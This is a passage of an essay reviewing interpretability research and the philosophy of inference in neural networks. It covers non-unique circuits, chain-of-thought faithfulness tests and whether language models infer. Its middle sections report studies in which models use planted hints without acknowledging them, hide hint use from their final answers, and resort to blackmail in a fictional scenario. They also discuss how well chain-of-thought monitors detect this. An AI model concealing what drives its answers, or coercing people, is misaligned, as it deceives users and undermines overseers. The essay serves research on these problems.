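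The circuits for different ranges had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found for only one range also helped with the others, and activations from one range could replace those from another. In every model except the smallest, a core common to most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. Even repeated searches within one range gave different circuits. The differences between ranges therefore don't show that the models copy rare words by a special mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks from a set of interchangeable circuits.

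A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one. To check this, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling memorised pairs. In six models that used different components for the two rules, the same procedure detected the differences in both circuits and functions. With the Pythia models, it could still have missed very small effects or differences inside a single component.

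Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems reach their decisions, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same account. Mahale studied one model, GPT-2 small, on the task with John and Mary. Using only settings from published work, Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to disable a connection and how to score a circuit.

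Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced an acceptable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contributed most and how many components were involved. Two combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement, with 41 per cent of the total, named the early layers, and the second most common, with 28 per cent, named the late ones. Holding the scoring method constant lowered the rate of disagreement to 59 per cent. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only what they implied about layers, the rate was still 27 per cent. Randomly drawn circuits differed 38 per cent of the time on that comparison, so the search finds something real about the model.

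Mahale also tested directly whether the circuits were interchangeable, by checking whether they got the same examples right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of examples, hardly more than chance. For example, two circuits that each got 90 out of 100 examples right, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on about 82 by chance.

The two studies may each be right about their own circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method the same and varied the words, whereas Mahale varied the method. About a third of Mahale's circuits have only ten connections and get only about half the examples right. They barely reproduce the model's success, so the differences between them don't show that good explanations differ. But the largest circuits are right about 95 per cent of the time, and even they agree little more than chance predicts. This is a problem for the view that any circuit will do.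 The comparison is demanding, though, because two circuits could share their main mechanism and still fail on different examples, depending on what the search removed around it. Swapping activations between the circuits would test for a shared mechanism more directly.

### Testing every subset

Some narrower questions have a single answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture, trained from different random weights. All six are right on at least 98.9 per cent of the sentences with names. In each model, the researchers tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They transferred a subset's outputs from one prompt to the other and counted the subset as sufficient if the model then gave the first prompt's answer more than 90 per cent of the time.

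GPT-2 small needed three heads, and the other five models needed two each. When the researchers extended the search to all 144 heads, they found exactly one sufficient pair in each of those five. They ran the same kind of test on 30 small recurrent networks that had learned to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Recurrent networks read their input one symbol at a time and carry activations forward. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but the smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

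The single pair of heads is compatible with the thousands of explanations in the XOR network. The pair is the smallest set of heads that carries the answer at the last position in the prompt, but identifying it doesn't explain how the model computed that answer. The result also depends on the threshold. At 95 per cent, the smallest set has three heads in some of the five models.

Researchers usually estimate a circuit's success from a batch of 100 prompts. With so few, they would accept a claim that is wrong by half a percentage point 38 per cent of the time. He and colleagues designed a test that limits such errors to 5 per cent and applied it to seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion weights. They stated their claims in advance, for instance that a certain number of attention heads was enough, and 220 of the 223 claims passed.

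The interpretability company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from the model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) wanted to know how much of such a group is necessary. He asked three smaller models who killed the father of the film's main character. The correct answer is Scar, but the models switched to Simba when he replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from a simpler question, who the main character is.

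Yavuz repeated this with other two-step questions. The replacement reversed the models' preference in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing random neurons never did. He tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that between one and eight neurons could be enough to reverse the preference. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so.

Separate subsets of neurons need not be separate mechanisms. Suppose six neurons each add one point to the right answer. If the right answer leads by 1.5 points, removing any two neurons reverses the result, so the six form three separate pairs that can each reverse it. If it leads by 3.5 points, four neurons must be removed, and any two groups of four overlap, even though each neuron contributes the same amount as before. Yavuz found a similar pattern, with separate subsets in 13 of 15 cases where the model was unsure and 4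 of 13 where it was confident, but he chose the line between unsure and confident after seeing some of the data.

His other experiment shows how easily a group of neurons can look more important than it is. In a small model answering questions about capital cities, switching off 12 selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while switching off random ones had no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had on other questions about capitals, almost nothing changed. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that they held information about the particular city.

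### Whether one explanation is needed

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, whichever is more convenient, because the two make identical predictions using different quantities. This is a good reply when two explanations agree about every intervention. If they agree only about the interventions tried so far, the choice between them may affect which intervention people try next. An engineer who accepts the statement about early layers will monitor or repair a different part of GPT-2 than one who accepts the statement about late layers.

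Stricter criteria could reduce the number of acceptable explanations. In the XOR experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit justifies rejecting a very different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover all the network's states and to justify leaving anything out. This would count against circuits that work only when the rest of the network is removed, and would favour "it counts the 1s" over either gate. They also recommend combining several kinds of evidence, which is how researchers distinguished the clock and pizza algorithms.

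*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, defends the more ambitious view that if a network handles new cases well, it already contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour. This "ur-explanation", named with the German prefix for "original", consists of the computations the network performs on the representations it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's.

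Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this view by adapting Putnam's argument for scientific realism, that scientific theories' success in predicting new results would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. They reason that it would likewise be a miracle if networks did so well on new data while their inner structure corresponded to nothing in the world. They extend this to researchers' explanations, arguing that an explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation if it correctly predicts the activations layer by layer and the representations it describes hold up under interventions. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

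The argument supports the existence of inner structure better than it supports the uniqueness of any one explanation. If several explanations of a network are equally successful, the success of each would be equally miraculous if it were false, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one. Requiring an explanation to match every layer is stricter than requiring it to match only the outputs, but comparing an algorithm's variables with the network's activations still requires an alignment map between them. If the ur-explanation is the complete calculation, it is unique, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that a full trace of the calculation is rarely a good explanation. They also hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to use the explanation for. A network could therefore have one mechanism and several good explanations of it.

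### Missing evidence and missing facts

Two systems with different mechanisms can be indistinguishable in one kind of experiment and easy to tell apart in another. He and colleagues describe a recurrent network of four noisy units and a chain of units without feedback that respond to inputs with exactly the same probabilities after a certain delay. No number of trials can distinguish the two using only those inputs and outputs. But if researchers also record one inner unit, about 17 trials are enough to give odds of 20 to 1.

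Most of the disagreement in Mahale's study probably comes from limited evidence too. The analysts' settings changed but GPT-2's weights did not, so if one analysis points to "early layers" and another to "late layers", at least one is wrong or incomplete. If a network has two groups of neurons that can each produce the answer, it is wrong to assume that a single group is responsible, but it is still a definite fact that there are two.

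If researchers allow every alignment map, a network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task. No fact then singles out one algorithm as the network's own, and more experiments would not help because all the algorithms would pass the tests. If researchers restrict the maps, whether a given algorithm aligns with the network is again a definite question that they can test. It is still unclear whether anything about the network makes one restriction the right one. The best candidate is what the network's later layers can do with the activations they receive.

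## Whether written-out reasoning shows the rule a model follows

Rules written in words seem to need no alignment map. A user can state a rule in the prompt, or a language model can write one in its chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. Anyone can read such a rule, change a word of it, and see whether the answer changes.

A chain of thought can affect the answer because a language model produces one token at a time and adds each token to its input. When a model writes "7 + 8 = 15, carry 1", the carry is explicit rather than tacit, and attention heads can retrieve it many tokens later.

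But a sentence's effect on a language model depends on the model's weights, which were fixed in training before anyone wrote the sentence. A processor's circuits, by contrast, give each stored instruction one fixed effect. Suppose a prompt defines "+" as subtraction, and the model writes "10 + 3 = 7". The definition helps to explain the 7 if it changed how the network processed "10 + 3". The network still had to take 3 from 10, and the prompt doesn't include a method for doing that. Writing out more steps makes each one smaller, but the weights must still carry it out. Carrying out a step requires no inner reader, any more than the adding circuit did, but what guides the network at each step remains an open question.

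### When plus means minus

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested whether models follow a stated rule when it conflicts with a familiar one. They wrote formal rules for a small programming language based on C and gave them to 11 models, along with programs. The models had to predict the final value of every variable without running the code.

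The researchers used three versions of the rules. One gave the symbols their ordinary meanings. Another swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction, "−" meant addition and "<" meant "greater than". The last replaced the familiar symbols and keywords with letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script, so the models could get their meanings only from the rules. The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage of 162 short programs whose final values the model predicted correctly using rules that each describe a single small step.

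| Model | No rules given | Ordinary rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, answering directly | 32 | 25 | 5 | 12 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, writing out steps | 75 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Success with ordinary rules is weak evidence that a model used them. The first two columns of figures show that GPT-5-mini got every program right both with and without the rules, so its answers fit the stated rules whether or not it used them.

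QwQ's drop from 98 to 7 per cent with swapped meanings is more revealing. The model could use unfamiliar rules, since it scored 86 per cent with the new symbols. It also scored 71 per cent with swapped meanings when Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in a different formal notation with larger steps. Most models could also match individual rules to descriptions in English. The most likely explanation is that "+" kept triggering addition despite the definition in the prompt. Accuracy alone can't confirm this, because a model can get a program wrong in many ways. A more direct test would check whether the wrong values are those that the ordinary rules would give.

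Writing out steps tripled Llama's score with ordinary rules and quadrupled it with new symbols, but did not raise it when familiar symbols such as "+" had swapped meanings. The steps helped the model keep track of a long calculation, but each one added another chance for it to read "+" in the ordinary way.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, by contrast, changed as the rules required. The programs looked the same under the ordinary and swapped rules, so the stated rules must have caused the change. This is good evidence that the rules guided the model, although it may have translated each "+" into "−" and then subtracted as usual. However, on automatically generated programs, typically about 800 lines long, its score fell from 69 per cent with the ordinary rules to 39 per cent with the swapped ones.

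The researchers also asked for a complete record of every rule applied and every intermediate state. Only four models produced any fully correct records, and the best score was 35 per cent. GPT-5-mini predicted the final values of 79 per cent of the short programs with swapped meanings, but gave a correct record for only 15 per cent. A single error makes a record incorrect, so the gap does not prove that the model reached its answers some other way. But even when a model gives the right answer, it may not be able to state the steps behind it. The models in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

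### The wording of a rule and its purpose

Unlike programming rules, legal and social rules often leave doubt about what they require. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, studied cases in which a rule's wording and purpose conflict. In one story, a restaurant owner posts the rule "No Dogs Permitted" to stop noisy interruptions by unruly pets. A blind man comes in with a well-trained guide dog, which breaks the wording but not the purpose. Another customer brings a naughty monkey, which goes against the purpose but not the wording.

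The five experiments covered 13 models. In the first, 115 people and four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, rated on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken the rule. Some saw stories that were already online, and others saw matching stories that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended.

Both a rule's wording and its purpose affected the ratings of people and of every model. Breaking the wording raised people's ratings by about 3.1 points in the old stories and 2.8 in the new ones. The researchers had not expected this difference, but all four models also gave the wording less weight in the new stories. Memorised answers to the old stories would not produce that pattern. When the researchers tested four newer models with different instructions and a reversed scale, the models' average ratings still correlated closely with people's (median correlation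 0.91).

The posted words alone therefore don't explain the ratings. A model that went only by "No Dogs Permitted" would treat the guide dog like an unruly one and allow the monkey. The story also gives the rule's purpose, but the prompt doesn't specify how much weight the purpose should get when it conflicts with the wording, so the models' way of applying the explicit rule is tacit.

Words in a prompt can also affect a model's answer when what they describe doesn't happen. People who have to wait 15 seconds before judging rely more on a rule's wording than people who have only four. Nunes and colleagues told models either that they had four seconds or that they had to reflect for 15, but the models answered with a single token in both cases, so neither instruction changed how much time they had to think. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 were unaffected. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in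 the same direction as people, while other models shifted differently.

In the last experiment, the researchers varied how much reasoning five models could do before answering. This made no detectable difference for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of breaking the wording fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort, and the open model GPT-OSS also changed somewhat. A small sample of the written reasoning was mostly about the wording, even when only the purpose was at issue. If this holds in larger samples, the written reasoning leaves out one of the two main influences on the models' judgments.

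### Planting a hint

Many researchers nevertheless treat a chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that build on chains of thought (244 out of 1,000) present them as a way to interpret a model. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it might have helped produce the answer. The model gave the false report about carrying the one, described earlier, after it had answered, so that report is not quite a counterexample.

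Researchers call a model's written-out reasoning, or chain of thought, faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the answer. To test this, they give the model a multiple-choice question twice, once with an added hint towards a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. They often use the rate of mentions as a measure of faithfulness.

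Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used in only 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason at length before answering, in only 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open models, with six kinds of hint and 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The text acknowledged the hint in between 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of each model's cases. Models acknowledged a hint supposedly taken from a stolen answer key 79 per cent of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 36 per cent.

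These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 75 per cent rather than 39, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. His rate for Qwen3.5-27B was 68 per cent when a single language model judged whether the texts acknowledged the hints, but 99 per cent when he scored the same texts with a keyword search backed by a panel of three models. The rates also depend on which part of the output researchers check. By a rough keyword count, GPT-OSS mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its chains of thought but in none of its final answers, so a user who saw only the answers would never learn of it.

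Newer models may also use hints in prompts less often. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used them much less than earlier models did, in some settings hardly at all, which made its existing tests less informative. When a model ignores a hint, researchers have no changed answers to examine, and they still don't know whether its written reasoning would mention other influences.

A model may leave a hint out of its written reasoning and still use that reasoning to reach its answer. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a short account of a computation spread over a whole network must omit something, so an omission may make the account incomplete rather than false. In some models, more than half the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. The argument is fair when the omitted influence is minor, but less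 convincing when the hint changed the answer and the text gives other reasons for it, because a reader would then most want to know about the hint.

The difficulty of using the hint also matters. A model can adopt a hint such as "the professor says B" without intermediate steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave models clues for questions they could not otherwise answer. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automatic monitor to detect the clue's use. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR suggests treating the text as a scratchpad instead of a story about the model's reasoning. A scratchpad need not list every influence, but it has to contain any working that the calculation depends on.

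### Working on the page or after the fact

A network may do the whole computation through its chain of thought, so that the answer depends on the earlier written steps. It may do only part of the computation this way, and also use internal processing that the text does not record. Or it may have computed the answer before writing the text, which is then only a rationalisation.

Written reasoning is more likely to show the rule a model follows if the model needs that reasoning to reach its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) links an airline to a fine through three facts: one company operates the airline under licence, a second company does the first one's ground handling, and the second was fined for withholding overtime pay. If a model connects the airline with the fine when it can write out its reasoning but not when it has to answer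 immediately, the paper counts the reasoning as necessary.

Another clue is how early the answer becomes available. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS on general-knowledge questions from the MMLU test and harder science questions from GPQA-Diamond. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the model's activations at each stage of the reasoning. They also cut the written reasoning short and made the model answer. Finally, they asked another language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

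On the general-knowledge questions, the probes and the forced answers were accurate long before the text revealed the answer. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90 per cent from the first step to the last. When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. On the science questions, the probes, the forced answers and the reader of the text all started with low accuracy and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement differed by 0.417 on general knowledge and 0.012 on science. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

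An early prediction from a probe doesn't prove that a model has settled on an answer, because the model may lean towards one that later steps could overturn. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 was 90 per cent confident of an answer about the programming language Python until its reasoning included a difference between two versions of the language. Both its text and the probe's prediction then changed.

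Researchers have to change the written reasoning to find out whether the answer depends on it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes replacing the whole chain with an ellipsis, or inserting a mistake that implies the opposite answer. If the answer stays the same, it apparently didn't depend on those words. In *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) penalised unfaithful reasoning to make models rely on what they wrote, but found that the answers were often still independent of what the reasoning said.

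An edit to a chain of thought may also have little effect because the new words don't suit the context. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared handwritten sentences with sentences the model produced when it was made to continue from the same point many times. In a fictional scenario where models could resort to blackmail, the handwritten sentences had little effect on the outcome, but some of the model's own sentences with a similar meaning cut the rate of blackmail by up to 100 per cent. Inserting a mistake that doesn't suit the context can therefore make a chain of thought look less important than it is.

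In the same study, the researchers took 40 questions on which a professor's hint had misled a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, and for each one picked a chain of thought that never mentioned the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue from there 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The more text they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which facts to mention. The word "Wait", which often precedes a change of mind, was also 30 per cent less common in the texts written with the hint. These texts fail the hint test, but their words clearly can affect the answer.

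Moving the text shows that it is enough to bring about the answer, but not that the original answer needed it. If a model settles on B and then writes a persuasive case for B, that case may also persuade a model that never saw the hint. The reverse swap separates these possibilities. The experimenter keeps the hint in the prompt and replaces the chain of thought with one that the model wrote without the hint, leaving out the sentence that states the answer. Suppose a model chooses B in 10 per cent of runs without the hint and 60 per cent with it. The simplest results would be:

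| How the hint affects the answer | Hint removed, hinted text kept | Hint kept, unhinted text used |
|---|---|---|
| Only through the text | 60% | 10% |
| Partly through the text | about 35% | about 35% |
| Before the text, which then makes no difference | 10% | 60% |
| Before the text, which is a persuasive rationalisation | up to 60% | 60% |

The right-hand column distinguishes text that the answer depended on from text that only supports it. This works only if the model continues from the replacement text instead of starting its reasoning over, so experimenters should also check what it writes next.

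### What a written step explains

The hint experiments test whether the text as a whole matters. For one step to count as the explanation, changing that step should also change the answer in the way the new content requires. Suppose a model adds 47 and 38 by writing "7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1", then "4 + 3 + 1 = 8", and answers 85. An experimenter changes "carry 1" to "carry 2", deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the model then writes "4 + 3 + 2 = 9" and answers 95, the written carry explains the tens digit.

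The deletion matters because a model can copy a conclusion without following the reasoning. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model choosing directions might simply repeat "turn right" from its text. In the sum, the experimenter has deleted the old total and 95 appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model can produce 95 only by using the altered carry.

If the model still answers 85, it may have ignored the altered carry or corrected it, since the sum is easy enough for the network to recompute the carry without writing anything. The test is more informative when the model can't do this, as with an intermediate result in a long multiplication.

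A step can pass this test and still be only part of the explanation. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that removing statements about self-preservation made almost no difference to what the models did, while removing statements that set out a plan had a larger effect. The planning statements therefore explain more of the outcome, even though readers might take the self-preservation statements as the motive.

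The written carry explains the 8 in 85, but not how the network got from "4 + 3 + 1" to 8. The network may use rotations, a collection of heuristics or a memorised sum. The text would look the same in each case, so finding out which one it uses still requires interventions on its activations.

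## When following a rule counts as reasoning

Even if interventions have settled which rule takes a network from one internal state to the next, someone may still doubt that the network reasons. A tacit rule for carrying guides the row of eight adders, but few people would say that the circuit reaches the total by thinking. Philosophers who study inference disagree about what reasoning requires beyond being guided by a rule.

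*What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) gives a standard example. A person wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so she concludes that the streets are wet. Logicians call this form of argument modus ponens. Another person might think of wet streets whenever he thinks of rain, only because the two have often gone together. Both arrive at the same thought, so if only the first person infers it, the difference must be in how they got there.

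### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

According to Boghossian's "taking condition", a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. The second part excludes someone who sees that the argument about the streets is good but believes its conclusion only because he has looked out of the window. The condition also helps explain why we hold people responsible for bad reasoning, since taking poor evidence to be good is something they do.

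It is hard to say what it is for a thinker to take her premises to support her conclusion. If it is a further belief that they support it, she must still get from that belief to the conclusion, and Carroll's Tortoise can ask for another premise. If it is following a general rule of inference, she may have to work out what the rule requires in this case, which looks like another inference. Wright (2012) replied to Boghossian that the taking condition should be dropped, and compared inference with rational action. Someone can open an umbrella because it is raining without first judging that rain is a reason to open one, and may similarly be able to draw a conclusion without first judging that the premises support it.

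Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also rejects the condition, arguing that it can't explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. Boghossian himself later observed that quick inferences like the one about the rain don't seem to include a separate state of taking. A weaker version of the condition may avoid these objections. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, outlines an unreflective kind of taking, in a comparison that covers both animals and people.

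The taking condition requires an agent who takes the premises to support the conclusion, and that agent is the whole thinker. The condition introduces an inner agent only if a theorist explains the taking by a part of the thinker that reads and approves the premises. It doesn't require an exact rule, because a person can take dark clouds to support a forecast of rain without having a rule for exactly how dark they must be.

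### A rule that acts on structure

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, reserve explicit taking for a richer kind of inference, in which the thinker is disposed to endorse the step. They call the basic kind a bare inferential transition. It has three conditions:

- The states involved are built from parts, as a sentence is and a picture is not.
- A rule built into the system applies to those states because of their structure.
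- No other factor is responsible for the transition.

The rule must also be logical, meaning it works the same way whatever the states are about. A system that always moved from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would have a built-in rule, but it would not be inferring, because the rule would be about rain and streets. For the same reason, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do not count the early stages of vision as inference.

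In one experiment, people saw a sentence of the form "if p, then q" for two and a half seconds, then "p" for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice it. This made q easier to process. But when the hidden sentence was q, p became no easier to process. If the first sentence had merely led people to associate p with q, each should have made the other easier to process. People apparently apply modus ponens without being aware of it, so inference need not be slow or deliberate.

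This theory needs no inner agent, since a built-in rule can operate as the AND gate does. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, a rule is built into a mind if it would describe every transition within its scope in the absence of performance errors, so a mind could have the rule and still break it most of the time. To tell whether a mind has the rule, we therefore have to know which transitions are errors, and Kripke's sceptic argued that the physical facts do not settle this. Researchers can sometimes remove an interfering factor, such as a distraction or a shortage of time, and see whether the mind then follows the rule. A neural network may have no such factor to remove if the same weights produce its right and wrong answers.

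### Similarity in place of a rule

In *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds* (2019), Cameron Buckner proposes a theory of inference meant to cover infants and animals as well. Lions rarely hunt giraffes, because a giraffe's kick can kill them. But some lions in the Selous Game Reserve in East Africa have learned that they can safely attack a giraffe stuck in a sandy river bed. On Buckner's account, a lioness judges that the scene is like earlier ones in which the hunt succeeded, and that judgement leads her to attack. He treats inference as a refined form of association rather than its opposite. The refinement lies partly in flexibility, since the same giraffe is dangerous on firm ground but safe to attack in deep sand.

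Buckner's theory requires neither an inner agent nor a clean rule, because similarity comes in degrees. It suits neural networks, which tend to treat inputs alike when their activations are close. But the theory may be too broad. Unless it requires a good deal of flexibility, the classifier that mistook snow for wolves would also count as inferring, since it classified new photographs by their similarity to old ones.

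### The same step in three networks

Suppose a network receives "if the wire is copper, it conducts" and "the wire is copper", and outputs "it conducts". This output fits the rule that takes "F(a)" and "if F(a) then G(a)" to "G(a)". But it is weak evidence of how the network works, because a network trained on ordinary text may link copper with conducting and ignore the word "if". Unfamiliar premises give better evidence because the network is less likely to have learned such a link.

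| Premises | A link from copper to conducting | A built-in rule of modus ponens | Similarity to familiar arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the wire is copper, it conducts. The wire is copper. | It conducts | It conducts | It conducts |
| If the wire is copper, it sings. The wire is copper. | It conducts | It sings | Probably "it sings" |
| If the wire is zib, it is dov. The wire is zib. | No answer | It is dov | "It is dov", if the pattern is familiar enough |
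| If the wire is copper, it conducts. The wire conducts. | Perhaps "it is copper" | No answer | Perhaps "it is copper" |

Right answers in the second and third rows would not show that the network uses modus ponens. It could have a copying circuit like those in the Pythia models, which finds the earlier occurrence of "the wire is copper" and repeats whatever came after it. Such a circuit works with any words, but it doesn't respond to "if", as a network must to apply modus ponens. It would also output "it sings" after "either the wire is copper or it sings" and "the wire is copper".

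To show that a network makes a bare inferential transition, researchers would have to find separate states for the condition ("the wire is copper") and the consequence ("it conducts"), and a mechanism that compares the condition with the other premise and passes on the consequence when the two match. The same mechanism would have to work for wires, streets and invented words, which would make it a case of causal systematicity. Activation patching could test this. If researchers replace the state for "it conducts" with a state for "it sings" recorded in another run, the network's conclusion should change to "the wire sings". If they instead replace the state for the condition with one that doesn't match the premise, the network should produce no conclusion.

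Buckner's theory does not require those separate parts, but researchers would have to find that the network represents the argument as similar to others it has processed, and that this similarity leads to the answer. Moving the representation towards those of arguments with no valid conclusion should make the network gradually less likely to output "it conducts". The network would also have to use similarity flexibly, so that the same words could lead to different conclusions in different contexts.

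To meet the taking condition, the network would need a state that distinguishes premises that support a conclusion from premises that don't, and this state would have to help produce the conclusion. If researchers suppressed it, the network should keep both premises but stop concluding that the wire conducts. Even this might not satisfy Boghossian, because a simple filter that blocks unsupported conclusions could behave the same way, and we wouldn't say that the filter takes one thing to support another. He requires the thinker herself to do the taking, so no discovery about a single part could be enough.

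### Whether language models only associate

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that ChatGPT doesn't think because thinkers are by nature rational and ChatGPT would not be rational if it thought. They call a thinker rational when her premises support her conclusions in most cases. Any premises ChatGPT had, they say, would be about patterns of words. It might have evidence that "Paris" often follows "the capital of France is", but if it concluded from this that Paris is the capital of France, it would be confusing words with what they stand for.

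That step is open to question, because word patterns can be evidence about the world. People often write "Paris" as the capital of France because it is the capital. A model's internal states may also represent more than words. For example, Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months using intermediate sums that need not appear anywhere in the text.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue against the other premise, that a thinker must be rational. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as incorrect still counts it as an inference. All three theories also allow for bad inferences, since someone can take bad evidence to be good, a system can have an invalid rule built into it, and a lioness can misjudge the depth of the sand. If making bad inferences is thinking, a thinker can be irrational.

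Stoljar and Zhang can accept that a bad inference is an inference, so examples of occasional mistakes don't answer their worry about a system whose premises never support its conclusions. They think it better not to describe such a system as having premises and conclusions at all.

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that language models, if they think at all, probably only associate. They classify a transition by what can change it. Someone who believes that bananas are yellow and then learns that they are red will stop inferring that a thing is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. Associations do not respond to reasons like this. A person who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel ill when he smells it even after he learns that poison made him sick. Psychologists weaken associations by extinction, such as repeatedly ringing a bell without bringing the food that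 used to follow, or by counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite reward or punishment. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that a transition is probably associative if only these methods, and not reasons, change it directly.

They apply the test to four ways of changing what a model does:

- Further training on text counts as extinction. A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will stop doing so after reading enough text in which other words follow.
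- Training on human ratings counts as counterconditioning. Low scores discourage a model from replying "that's a stupid question".
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, does not count as direct. It affects every transition at once, so they compare it to stimulating a brain with electrodes.
- Chatting seems to supply reasons, but the weights stay the same during a conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights. A statement in the prompt therefore can't become a belief, and without a belief it can't be the model's reason for anything.

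The main argument, about chatting, relies on too narrow a view of what a premise can be. A person with severe amnesia may forget a new fact within minutes, but she can draw conclusions from it while she remembers it. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, along with lasting beliefs. A language model's activations could hold such a judgement during a conversation even though its weights do not change.

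Conversations also provide the contrast that the test requires, because some transitions in some models respond to what the model is told and others do not. When Thimmaiah and colleagues swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, Gemini 2.5 Pro adapted on short programs, much as a person stops inferring "yellow" from "banana". QwQ usually failed to adapt, like the man who still feels sick at the smell of lutefisk.

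Another difficulty is that the way a transition can be changed may be poor evidence of how it works. Nobody could give the network for modulus 113 a reason to answer a sum differently, so only training or direct changes to its weights could alter its answers. The test would therefore class its additions as associative. But Gottlieb and colleagues define an association as a stored link through which one state activates another, whereas the network added new pairs of numbers by combining angles. People also learn rules by drill and correction, and a pupil who learned long division that way is still doing division.

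Gottlieb and colleagues also leave aside direct edits to a model's weights, which they suspect fit the same pattern. An edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome in one step is much more specific than raising the temperature, but it involves neither repeated exposure nor reward. It doesn't give the model a reason either, so it doesn't show that the model infers. But it does mean there are direct ways of changing a transition besides the two kinds of conditioning and rational persuasion.

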